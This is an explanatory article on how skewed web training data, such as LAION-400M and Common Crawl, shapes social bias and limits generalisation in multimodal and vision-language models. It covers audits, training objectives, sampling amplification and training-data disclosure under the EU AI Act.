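# Training data bias in multimodal language models and the limits of their generalisation

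## What are multimodal models trained on, and what do "bias" and "generalisation" mean here?

A multimodal large language model takes images as well as text, and sometimes audio or video, and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and operate software from screenshots. These models belong to the wider class of vision-language models, which also includes matching models such as CLIP that only score how well a caption fits a picture. Developers train nearly all vision-language models on material from the web, where some people, places and objects appear millions of times and others hardly ever. "Training data bias" is the usual name for the effect of this uneven coverage on a model's answers. Generalisation is how far a model's abilities extend to images unlike those it was trained on.

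### How the models are built

The most common design, outlined in *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025), joins a separately pretrained image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the sizes that Shukor, Fini and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), gives 256 patches. The language model uses its own vectors for words and word fragments (tokens), so the connecting network has to convert the encoder's output into vectors of that kind. The language model then receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the user's question, and produces its answer one token at a time.

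The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an Alibaba model in which an encoder of about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) feeds a language model that has 235 billion in the largest version. A connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. The encoder started as SigLIP-2, a matching model like CLIP, and the language model started as Qwen3, which was trained on text. The largest part of the system had therefore learned a great deal about how things usually are from written descriptions alone, before it was trained on any images.

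Engineers call this arrangement late fusion because separate components process the image and the text before the two are combined. In its simplest form, which the open model LLaVA made popular, the encoder is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that this keeps training simple, but the encoder can't adapt to the language model because it gets no corrections from it. If the encoder loses a distinction, later components can't recover it from the encoder's output.

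The alternative is to train one model on text and images together from the start. Shukor and colleagues define a "native" multimodal model as one that uses no pretrained language model or image encoder. Their early-fusion version has no image encoder at all. A single linear layer turns raw image patches into vectors, and one network does the rest of the processing. "Early fusion" refers to where images enter the network, not when they enter training, and the same group also trained native models with late fusion.

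Company reports use "native" more loosely. Moonshot AI calls its Kimi K2.5 native, but the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describes a model built from a nearly finished text model and an encoder descended from SigLIP. Tencent's Youtu Foundation Model Team (2026), in *Youtu-VL 2.0*, includes images from the start of pretraining but borrows its encoder from Qwen3-VL. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the 12-billion-parameter model takes image patches directly, while the others use frozen encoders, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

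| Model | Image encoder | Language model | When images come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA in its simplest form | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained on text | After text training |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP-2, with further training | Qwen3 | After text training |
| Kimi K2.5 | SigLIP descendant, with further training | Nearly finished Kimi K2 | Alongside about 15 trillion further tokens of mixed text and images |
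| Youtu-VL 2.0 | From Qwen3-VL, with further training | New | From the onset of pretraining |
| Early-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues | None | New | From the onset of pretraining |

In favour of native training, Shukor and colleagues suggest that separately trained parts may bring in biases that stop a model from making full use of the links between image and text. However, the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes that native training needs far more image-text data and can destabilise the language model early on. Native training also still relies on web data. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual native set-up as one where training corrects the model only on the text it predicts. The image is only context, so a detail that no caption or question touches on has little effect on what the model learns.

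### What each stage of training uses

The order of training stages is fairly settled for models that join separate parts. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* lists them as encoder pretraining, alignment of the connector to a pretrained language model, instruction training, and reinforcement learning.

The language model first learns from text by predicting the next token in web pages, code and other writing. Kimi K2, the base of Kimi K2.5, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The encoder learns from images paired with captions. The easiest captions to collect are alt text, the short descriptions attached to images on web pages, and developers collect them in very large numbers. *Qwen-VL* (2023), which describes an early model in the Qwen line, reports starting with 5 billion image-text pairs and keeping 1.4 billion after cleaning. The remaining text was 77.3% English and 22.7% Chinese, with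 no other languages.

To join the vision and language components, the Qwen Team first trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-in-image data, then trained every component on roughly a trillion more. The larger set added web documents with pictures placed within the text, images with object locations marked, questions about images, science material and a little video, plus plain text to maintain the model's language skills. Two further rounds of training extended the model to long documents and long videos.

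Training mixtures vary considerably in how much of the data is images. Shukor and colleagues used 45% image-caption pairs, 45% documents that interleave text and images, and 10% text by default. In the early stages of training Youtu-VL 2.0, multimodal tokens make up only 10% to 15% of the total, so a model can be multimodal from the start of training and still learn mostly from text.

Raw alt text also matters less than it used to. The Qwen Team used one of its earlier models to rewrite web captions into fuller descriptions that cover attributes, layout and surroundings. The new captions presumably carry over that model's tendencies.

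Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction training is a form of fine-tuning that uses requests paired with good answers. Qwen3-VL's dataset for this stage has about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. The Kimi Team used only text at this stage and relied on the earlier joint training to carry the skills over to images.

A model can often answer a question about a picture from the question alone, and both teams took precautions against this. When assembling examples of long step-by-step reasoning, the Qwen Team discarded mathematics problems that a language model could solve without the image. The Kimi Team observed that after text-only instruction its model "sometimes ignored" visual inputs, so it chose reinforcement learning tasks that explicitly require using them.

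In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a problem, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The data are mostly problems with checkable answers rather than examples to copy. For Kimi K2.5, the reward on a counting task depends on how far the answer is from the true count, and the reward on a reading task depends on how many characters differ from the correct text. For open-ended requests, which a rule can't score, a judging model gives the score. Some developers also use data on which answers people prefer. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists human-preference data alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data.

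Outsiders know little about the training data of closed models beyond broad categories. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, describes the languages in Gemini 3 Pro's data as "representative of the internet in general" and lists the main web sources as educational, government, legal and research sites. This is not enough detail to work out how often any particular thing appears in the data.

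### Three meanings of "bias"

Data skew is a difference between how often things occur in the data and how often they occur in the world, or would occur in a balanced set. A family photo album is skewed relative to the family's life because it has many pictures of birthdays and beaches and almost none of the weekly shop. Data can also match the world without being balanced. For example, if nine in ten of a country's nurses are women, and nine in ten of its photographs of nurses show women, the photographs reflect the workforce but are skewed relative to an even split.

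Developers also skew the data when they select it. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (Li, Ding and Chen, 2024) describes how LLaVA's developers chose captions by their noun phrases. They excluded phrases that occurred fewer than three times and kept a random 100 captions for any phrase that had more than 100, which made common phrases more evenly represented. For its data on named things such as animals, landmarks and foods, the Qwen Team instead sampled prominent ones more heavily and kept small amounts of obscure ones for coverage. Both methods are defensible, but they skew the same web data differently.

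Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes, judges or serves groups of people. For example, a model is biased if it regularly describes a man in a white coat as a "doctor" and a woman in an identical coat as a "nurse". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) defines bias as a non-random error that makes a system less accurate for one entity than for another. The survey treats fairness as equal representation, so an image generator is fair with regard to gender if it produces men and women with equal probability. These definitions cover different things, so a generator can draw equal numbers of men and women and still stereotype them, for example by putting every woman in an apron.

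The survey also repeats an older classification of gender bias into denigration, stereotyping, recognition and under-representation. Under-representation is a matter of counts, so it is a form of data skew. The meaning of "bias" often shifts in this way. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Blodgett and co-authors of more than 140 articles on bias in language processing, which found that the articles' stated motives were usually vague and inconsistent. Blodgett's group asked researchers to explain why the behaviour they call biased is harmful.

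The remaining meaning of "bias" concerns training priors rather than groups. A training prior is a regularity learned in training that pushes the model towards the usual answer. The prior answer is the one the model favours whatever the image shows. If a model is shown a close-up of a four-leaf clover and says it has three leaves, it has given the prior answer, which is true of most clovers but not this one. That mistake is harmless, but the same failure could be serious with a medical scan or a damaged machine part.

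(Engineers have further uses for the word. "Inductive bias" means the assumptions built into a design, and a "bias" can simply be a number that a network adds to a sum.)

### Grades of generalisation

A model generalises when it answers correctly on inputs that were not in its training data. How impressive this is depends on how those inputs differ from the training data, and the cases fall roughly into four grades. A model that has learned from many ordinary photographs of zebras can illustrate them.

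- **A new example of a familiar kind.** The model gets a zebra photograph it has never met, taken much like the others. Most everyday use is of this sort.
- **A new image style.** The zebra is now an embroidery or a child's drawing. The animal is the same, but colour, texture and outline have all changed. This is a plain case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use.
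- **A new combination of known parts.** A zebra stands on an escalator. Zebras and escalators are both familiar, the pairing is not. Combinations multiply fast: a thousand objects in a hundred settings make 100,000 pairs, and no collection from the web will cover them evenly.
- **A case that contradicts what is usual.** The zebra has five legs. Researchers make counterfactual images like this one on purpose, to break a familiar regularity, though nature supplies some too, the four-leaf clover among them.

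Frequencies in the training data are of little help in the escalator example, but in the five-legged zebra example they strongly favour the wrong answer, so a model that relies on them does worse than one that had never seen a zebra. The boundaries between the grades are not sharp, since an odd pairing also goes against expectation. Assigning a test image to a grade also requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders mostly don't know for closed models.

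### Why one mechanism connects the two subjects

Training by prediction rewards the answer that was most often right, given what the model could extract from the input. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 clovers in the training data have three leaves and the rest have four, and that the evidence in one photograph favours four leaves over three by 50 to 1. The combined odds of four leaves are 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20, so the best guess is still "three". Now suppose that nine in ten captioned surgeons are men, and that a picture of a masked surgeon favours a woman by 3 to 1. The combined odds of a woman are 3 to 9, so the best guess is "man". Training pushes a network's answers towards these guesses, although the network doesn't do the calculation explicitly.

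The arithmetic is the same in both cases, although the clover error would count as poor generalisation and the surgeon error as social bias. Neither lowers an average score much. A model that answered "three" for every clover would be right 99.9% of the time on data like its training set. All of its mistakes would be about the unusual clover, just as the mistakes in the surgeon's case are about women.

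Skewed frequencies in the training data don't explain every bias or error. A collection with equal numbers of men and women can still describe them in unequal terms, and an encoder that works from too few pixels may miscount leaves even if the data has no skew. Skewed data also doesn't make the error inevitable. If the model drew evidence a hundred times stronger from the same photograph, the odds would be about five to one in favour of four leaves, even with the same training data.

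## What is over-represented in the training data, and what is missing?

Measuring data skew requires counting what a dataset contains, but most training sets are closed to outsiders. Much of the evidence therefore comes from LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-caption pairs. The pairs come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the captions are the images' alt text. Several open versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-400M.

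### People in LAION-400M

LAION-400M has no labels for the people in its images, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to add them in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION distributes links rather than images, and some links no longer work, so the team used the 376 million image-text pairs it could still download in September 2022. An object detector drew boxes around 277 million apparent people. The team dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels stop matching human ones reliably below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

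There were too many boxes to label by hand, so the team trained classifiers. For gender, three multimodal large language models each sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The team picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of them ones on which the three models agreed, and fine-tuned a SigLIP model on most of these. For race and ethnicity, the team searched the alt text for words, such as country names, tied to seven categories, then kept only the boxes that all three models put in the same category.

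The gender labels are fairly reliable. The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, although three other models had already agreed on most of these. On two datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%. Two people also labelled 648 images, and the classifier never chose "male" where they chose "female", or the reverse. The disagreements were over who counted as unclear or mixed.

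The labels for race and ethnicity are much less reliable. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.64 between the classifier and the human annotators, and 0.65 between the two annotators. The classifier therefore agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other, but two people often disagree about the same photograph, for instance over who looks Latino and who looks White. All these labels record how someone appears to others, not how that person identifies, and the gender labels include only men and women.

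About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the images show both. White people make up about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes show no clear sign of race or ethnicity, so White people account for more than half of the rest. Unreliable labels probably don't explain this lead, because it grew when the team accepted only the classifier's more confident answers. South Asian people appear in fewer than a quarter as many boxes as White people, although South Asia has about a quarter of the world's population.

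The same audit also examined what captions accompany each group. The team collected every image whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words, set aside the images with unclear or mixed labels, and worked out each group's share of the rest. It then compared this with the group's usual share:

change = (share among images with crime words ÷ usual share in the dataset) − 1

Girrbach and colleagues found that some groups make up a larger share of the images with crime words than of the dataset as a whole. The share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, an increase that would take a group from 2% of the dataset to 6.12% of these images. The share was 57% higher for men, 51% for Black people, 20% for Southeast Asian people, 19% for Latino people and 13% for South Asian people. It was 22% lower for both White and East Asian people.

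These are relative changes, so a group's share of the images can triple and still be small. Alt text describes the whole image, so the person in a picture captioned with a crime word could be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer rather than a criminal. The word list also includes "battery", "warrant" and "assassin", which could bring in phone parts, legal forms and video games. Some of the increase for men may reflect real differences, since men are the large majority of prisoners nearly everywhere. The increase for Middle Eastern people is harder to explain that way. News coverage of war and terrorism seems a likelier source, and "terrorist" is on the list.

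Two further measurements gave similar results. The team scored the emotional tone of the captions with VADER, which uses a list of rated words. Excluding neutral captions, 33% were negative for men, 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. Trained sentiment classifiers gave broadly the same results. The team also had a model describe each person and looked for topics that appeared unusually often with each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, markets and food for Southeast Asian women, and ageing, pregnancy and flowers for White people. The topics for White people are ordinary ones unrelated to being White, which Girrbach and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset treats White people as the default. A few associations are puzzling, such as "volcanic eruption" for Black women. This last measurement is weaker than the others because a model wrote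 the descriptions, and some of the associations could come from that model rather than the dataset.

### Hateful captions

Birhane and Prabhu (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether a bigger sample of the web dilutes its worst material. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, a later set from the same organisation with 2.32 billion English pairs. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) describes the method. The auditors drew 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger one, taking 100,000 from each file. A language classifier then estimated how likely each caption was to be hateful, targeted at someone, or aggressive. The "Hate Content Rate" is the share of captions whose score passes a chosen threshold.

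The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger set. That set also has almost six times as many captions, so it contains roughly six and a half times as many hateful ones. Birhane and Prabhu still found traces of hateful, targeted and aggressive text after conservative filtering.

The comparison covers only two datasets, which differ in when and how LAION collected them as well as in size, so it can't show that more data generally means more hate. The classifier also processed only the captions, so it would miss a degrading picture with a bland caption and could flag a news caption that quotes an insult. But the result is evidence against the idea that scale alone makes the data cleaner.

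### Languages and countries

Common Crawl matters beyond LAION because developers of large language models also use it for text. In a post about widening its coverage, Common Crawl acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content". It checks each HTML page with a detector that can identify 160 languages and counts the page under its main language. Its language figures are therefore shares of pages, not of words or images.

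In the August 2026 crawl, 122 languages and language varieties each had less than 0.1% of the pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tabulation of the official statistics. Gujarati's roughly 65 million native speakers are about 0.8% of the world's population, but the language had only 0.0127% of the pages, a share some sixty times smaller. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, had 0.0046%. The title's total of 1.7 billion speakers is a preliminary estimate, because only seven of the 122 entries have speaker numbers traced to a source.

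Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend on the counting method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, compared with 6.0% for Spanish and 5.9% for German. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) puts English at only 22% of the pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, argues that earlier methods favoured English because they didn't allow for sites in several languages. For example, a hotel chain with an English home page and versions in twenty other languages can count as one English site or as many pages that are mostly not in English.

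If the lower figure is right, English's share of the web is only slightly larger than the share of the world's people who speak it as a first or second language. The skew towards English would then be milder than people usually suppose, but Gujarati would still be under-represented. A training set can also have a different mix of languages from the web. Qwen-VL's training data, for example, was filtered to keep only pairs with English or Chinese text.

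Skew by country is harder to measure. The usual clue is the ending of a web address, and Common Crawl found that 42% of the addresses in its March 2025 crawl had country endings such as .de or .in. Another 55% had generic endings, including .com and .net, which Common Crawl notes cannot be assigned to a region. A website's address also doesn't show where its photographs were taken. A travel agency in Munich may post hundreds of pictures of Kenya, though these would show more wildlife than everyday life. Girrbach and colleagues report a geographical imbalance in LAION-400M and conclude that the dataset over-represents Western culture.

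### What captions leave out

Captions can give a model a lopsided account of people and things even when a dataset's images show them in the right proportions, because people write captions for other people. They mention what is worth mentioning and skip what any reader can see or would assume, a habit called reporting bias. For example, someone who posts a holiday picture writes "Anna on the coast road", not "a person with two arms on a bicycle with two wheels, to the left of a wall".

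Some kinds of statement are rare in captions, however many image-caption pairs a developer collects. People writing captions seldom mention how many ordinary parts an object has, its usual colour, or which object is to the left of another. They hardly ever mention that something is absent unless they expected it to be there, as in "the bride without her shoes". A model trained on such captions therefore has very few examples from which to learn how the word "no" relates to a picture.

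Reporting bias can also mean that something rare in a dataset's images is mentioned more often in the captions than something common. Most clovers in photographs have three leaves, but the captions call them "clover". The phrase "four-leaf clover" is much more common than "three-leaf clover", because people only mention the number of leaves when it is unusual.

Audits that search only captions have the same problem. A writer who takes for granted that a person is White is unlikely to mention it, so a word search will miss most White people in the data. Girrbach and colleagues argue that alt text contains too little information to show who is in the images, so they labelled the images themselves.

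Photographers' habits also skew the data, and captions can't correct for them. For example, sellers usually set a watch to about ten past ten before photographing it.

Rewriting the captions with a model, as the Qwen Team did, probably adds some of the missing details about attributes and layout. It is less likely to add information about which objects are absent, since a model describing an image, like a person, is unlikely to list what isn't there.

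### What filters remove

Raw image-text pairs from the web include many captions like "IMG_2041" and "click to enlarge", so developers filter them, often by discarding pairs that CLIP scores as poor matches. LAION-400M also filtered its pairs by how closely text and image were related, before removing duplicates and low-quality entries.

CLIP learned to match captions with images from web data that has its own gaps. An accurate caption that names a Nigerian dish may get a low score because CLIP's training data contained few examples of the dish, so the model does not connect the name with the picture. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined this effect in DataComp's CommonPool, a large public collection of web image-text pairs that researchers use to compare ways of selecting training data. With OpenAI's CLIP as the filter, data related to LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions was more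 likely to be excluded, and in general under-represented groups were removed at higher rates than over-represented ones.

Even a moderate difference in these rates changes the mix. Suppose nine in ten pairs in a pool come from Western countries, and a filter keeps 30% of those but only 20% of the others. Out of every 100 pairs, it keeps 27 Western and 2 non-Western pairs, so the non-Western share falls from 10% to about 7%. If a developer trains a new CLIP model on the filtered pairs and uses it to filter the next pool, the share could fall again.

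Filtering has a real benefit, and developers choose their filters by measuring it, but *Who's in and who's out?* criticises how they measure it. The makers of LAION and DataComp justified the CLIP filter with results on particular tests, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A filter can raise that accuracy while removing people and places that ImageNet hardly covers, a loss the score would not show.

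A matching filter is also poorly suited to removing hateful text because it only checks whether the words fit the picture. It can pass an insult that describes the picture accurately and reject a polite caption that uses unfamiliar vocabulary.

### What developers disclose

None of these audits covers the training data of a leading commercial model. LAION-400M dates from 2021, and current models learn from far more material, which their developers filter, rewrite and supplement using mostly undisclosed methods. The audits are still relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, so their data presumably started with many of the same skews. It is unknown how much of the skew remains after developers process and supplement the data. OpenAI, for example, generates synthetic data for languages and subjects where specialised material is scarce.

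Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content on an official template. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the paper that sets out these dates, also reports a search in January 2026 that found five summaries, none from a major provider.

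The large developers have since published summaries of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 are typical.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
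| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | None |
| Languages | Multilingual, "strong English coverage" | Seven languages named as examples, no shares |
| Public sources named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Period of the developer's own crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |

The sizes are bands set by the template, so "more than 1 billion" images could mean two billion or two hundred billion. Neither document gives a share for any language, country or group of people. Anthropic groups Korean with Basque and Breton as languages with "comparably lower volumes" and gives no quantity for any of them. OpenAI gives a crawling period that starts more than two years before the company existed, so its data presumably includes pages that someone else collected. Google uses a single summary for its whole Gemini 3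 Pro family.

The template doesn't ask for the proportions that a researcher needs to study skew, partly because of the law's purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the summaries as a way to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A photographer, for example, wants to know whether a company copied a particular website, which doesn't require proportions. Blankvoort and colleagues also point to a recital in the Act under which a summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed.

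Even judged by the law's own aims, the summaries provide little information. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, grades them for transparency and usefulness. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that most providers mention Common Crawl but don't specify which version they used. Anyone who knew the version could download it and measure the skew in that part of the data, at least before filtering. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains.

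The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models that it believes need one but have none. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The best grades went to small or publicly funded developers, including Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, so a much fuller summary is clearly possible. But the grades reflect how well a developer filled in the template, and even an A+ doesn't require a count of who or what appears in the images.

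A few weeks after enforcement started, the Commission demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

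## How does a skew in the data become a skew in the model?

A model prefers common answers because of its training objective, not because developers tell it to. The objective is a formula that calculates a penalty, called the loss, which training reduces. Language models learn to predict the next token, and matching models such as CLIP learn to pair images with captions. Under either objective, a model lowers its loss by learning how often things occur together.

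### Predicting the next token

At each position in a training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(sum over all positions t) log p(token t | image, earlier tokens)

The vertical bar means "given". The loss at a position is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

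Suppose many training captions begin "The nurse finished", and the next word is "her" in 70% of them and "his" in 30%. Suppose also that nothing in the images helps to tell the two cases apart. If the model gives "her" a probability of q and "his" the rest, its average loss at that word is:

average loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 1.39 for q = 0.99. The lowest value is at q = 0.7, the frequency in the data. Training therefore pulls the model away from an even split and from certainty. As with the masked surgeon, the 70% matters most when the model gets little evidence from the image.

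### Matching images to captions

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for captions, and each produces a vector of length 1. Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. *DiffCLIP* (2025) sets out the calculation:

S(i, j) = (vector of image i · vector of caption j) ÷ τ

loss for image i = −log [exp S(i, i) ÷ (exp S(i, 1) + … + exp S(i, N))]

The dot product is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions, and τ controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right caption out of the N in the batch, where the wrong captions are those of the other images. A second loss covers the reverse task of finding the right image for each caption, and training reduces the average of the two losses.

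*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a proof of which similarity scores minimise this type of loss. They equal a quantity called pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

best S = log [p(image, caption) ÷ (p(image) × p(caption))] + constant

The fraction compares how often an image and a caption occur together with how often they would if someone shuffled the captions. Suppose half of the pictures of people show women, but 70% of the pictures captioned "nurse" do. If the model can make out only gender, a picture of a woman goes with "nurse" 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 times as often as it would by chance, and a picture of a man 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 times as often. The best possible CLIP would then score "nurse" higher for the woman than for the man.

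Because the formula divides by overall frequency, being common does not by itself raise a group's ideal score. The score rises when the group appears with a word more often than its overall share would predict. The formula also treats links the same way whether or not people would consider them relevant. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that lowering the CLIP loss raises a guaranteed minimum for the information that the image and caption vectors share. The links between "nurse" and a stethoscope and between "nurse" and women both add to that shared information.

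### How 70% becomes 100%

A model can learn the frequencies in its data perfectly and still give more lopsided answers than the data. Suppose 70% of the training images for "nurse" show women, and the model learns this proportion exactly. If it samples from what it learned, 70% of its nurses will be women, but if it always picks the most likely answer, all of them will be. Many systems use a setting in between, called a lower temperature, which raises each probability to a power before sampling.

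| How the model chooses | Share of nurses who are women |
|---|---|
| Samples from the learned probabilities | 70% |
| Squares the probabilities, then samples | 84% |
| Cubes the probabilities, then samples | 93% |
| Always picks the likeliest answer | 100% |

Developers have a good reason to favour the most likely answer. If 70% of the nurses in the data are women and the model has to guess the gender of a masked nurse, always guessing "woman" is right 70% of the time, while sampling in proportion to the data is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

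Image generators are the best place to observe this effect, because researchers can change the sampling settings and leave the trained model alone. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. A setting called the guidance scale, w, controls how strongly the prompt steers the process:

p(image | prompt, w) ∝ p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

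The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". At w = 1 the formula gives the distribution the model learned, and higher values of w favour images more typical of the prompt. If men and women are equally common overall, the nurse example gives 84% women at w = 2, the same result as squaring.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how guidance scale affects the share of women in generated images, using prompts for 33 occupations at five scales. When only the scale changed, the share of women that FLUX.2 generated for an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average. Stronger guidance increased the male majority in 96.2% of the cases tested for occupations in which most US workers are men, but it increased the female majority in only 39.6% of cases for occupations in which most are women.

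Kim and colleagues trace the difference to guidance. At each step, the generator compares its prediction for the prompt with its prediction for a blank prompt and exaggerates how they differ. FLUX.2's blank-prompt predictions leaned towards women, so this pushed the pictures towards men. When the team shifted the blank prompt towards "male", the gap between male and female amplification narrowed from 8.2 to 4.7 points.

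The number of sampling steps can also change how skewed a generator's pictures are. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, generally rising with more steps. They also trained smaller models on data with a known skew. The pictures from these models were less skewed than the data when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more skewed when guidance was strong. A figure for a generator's bias is therefore incomplete without the settings used to produce it.

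### Shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data but doesn't define the thing to be recognised. For example, most photographs of trains include rails, but a train can stand in a museum hall without them, and a photograph of a railway line may show a cow instead of a train. Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on such a cue because it is easier to learn than the thing itself.

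Suppose half of a set of images show trains, and rails are visible in 95% of those and 5% of the rest. A model that gives even odds for every image has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses only the presence of rails, and is suitably confident in its predictions, has a loss of 0.20. This shortcut requires detecting only two parallel lines, yet it provides about 71% of the possible improvement. To remove the remaining 0.20, the model would have to learn what locomotives and carriages look like from every angle. CLIP's multiple-choice task makes the shortcut even easier, because if only one image in a batch has rails, the rails are enough to pick out the caption about a train.

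CLIP behaves much as this example suggests. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped test images by background and recorded which classes CLIP predicted most often for each. For railway tracks, the top predictions were "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the object on the tracks was something else. For gardens, they included "rain barrel" and "park bench". The paper attributes this to how often these objects and backgrounds appear together in CLIP's training data. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how often they do, because the company has never released the data.

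The effect of a skew can be large even when the model still gets most cases right. *Waterbirds* is a test set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For land birds, its accuracy fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water.

*SpurLens* (2025) found that multimodal large language models miss objects when the usual cues are absent and report objects that aren't there when the cues are present. The models often still reported an object after the researchers had cut it out of the picture.

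Models can also fail on unusual backgrounds for reasons other than a shortcut. *CounterAnimals* is a test set of natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, and many CLIP models do worse on the uncommon ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for the models it examined, reliance on the background can't be the only reason for the gap. Photographs taken in uncommon surroundings may be harder in other ways, such as the animal being half hidden. *From What to How* (2025) also found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than simple linear classifiers. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing inside the image.

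### Testing the link on LAION-400M

If models learn social associations from co-occurrence, the words that appear most often with women in the data should also be the ones the model links most closely with women. Girrbach and colleagues tested this using their labels for the people in LAION-400M. They took words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two existing lists and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 words from the larger list and 356 from the smaller one.

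For each word c, the dataset measure starts with all the captions that contain c. The team kept those whose images showed only women or only men, then calculated the share that showed women. The measure for CLIP compares how similar the word's vector is to the vectors of two sets of images:

d(c) = (mean similarity of c to images of women − mean similarity of c to images of men) ÷ standard deviation of c's similarity to all of these images

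A positive d(c) means that CLIP links the word more closely with women. Because d(c) depends on which images represent men and women, the team calculated it with three image sets. The team then fitted a straight line that predicts d(c) from the share of women in the data.

R² is the usual measure of how well such a line fits. It is 0 if the line predicts no better than the average and 1 if it predicts perfectly. For the larger list of words, R² was 0.57 with CausalFaces and 0.64 with Phase, both outside image sets, and 0.71 with images from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, although the fit was worse for the smaller list, which has more general words that often describe things other than people.

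For image generators, the team generated at least 100 images per word with both Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and calculated the share that showed women. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. These generators were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger collection, so the comparison depends on the two collections associating words with men and women in similar ways.

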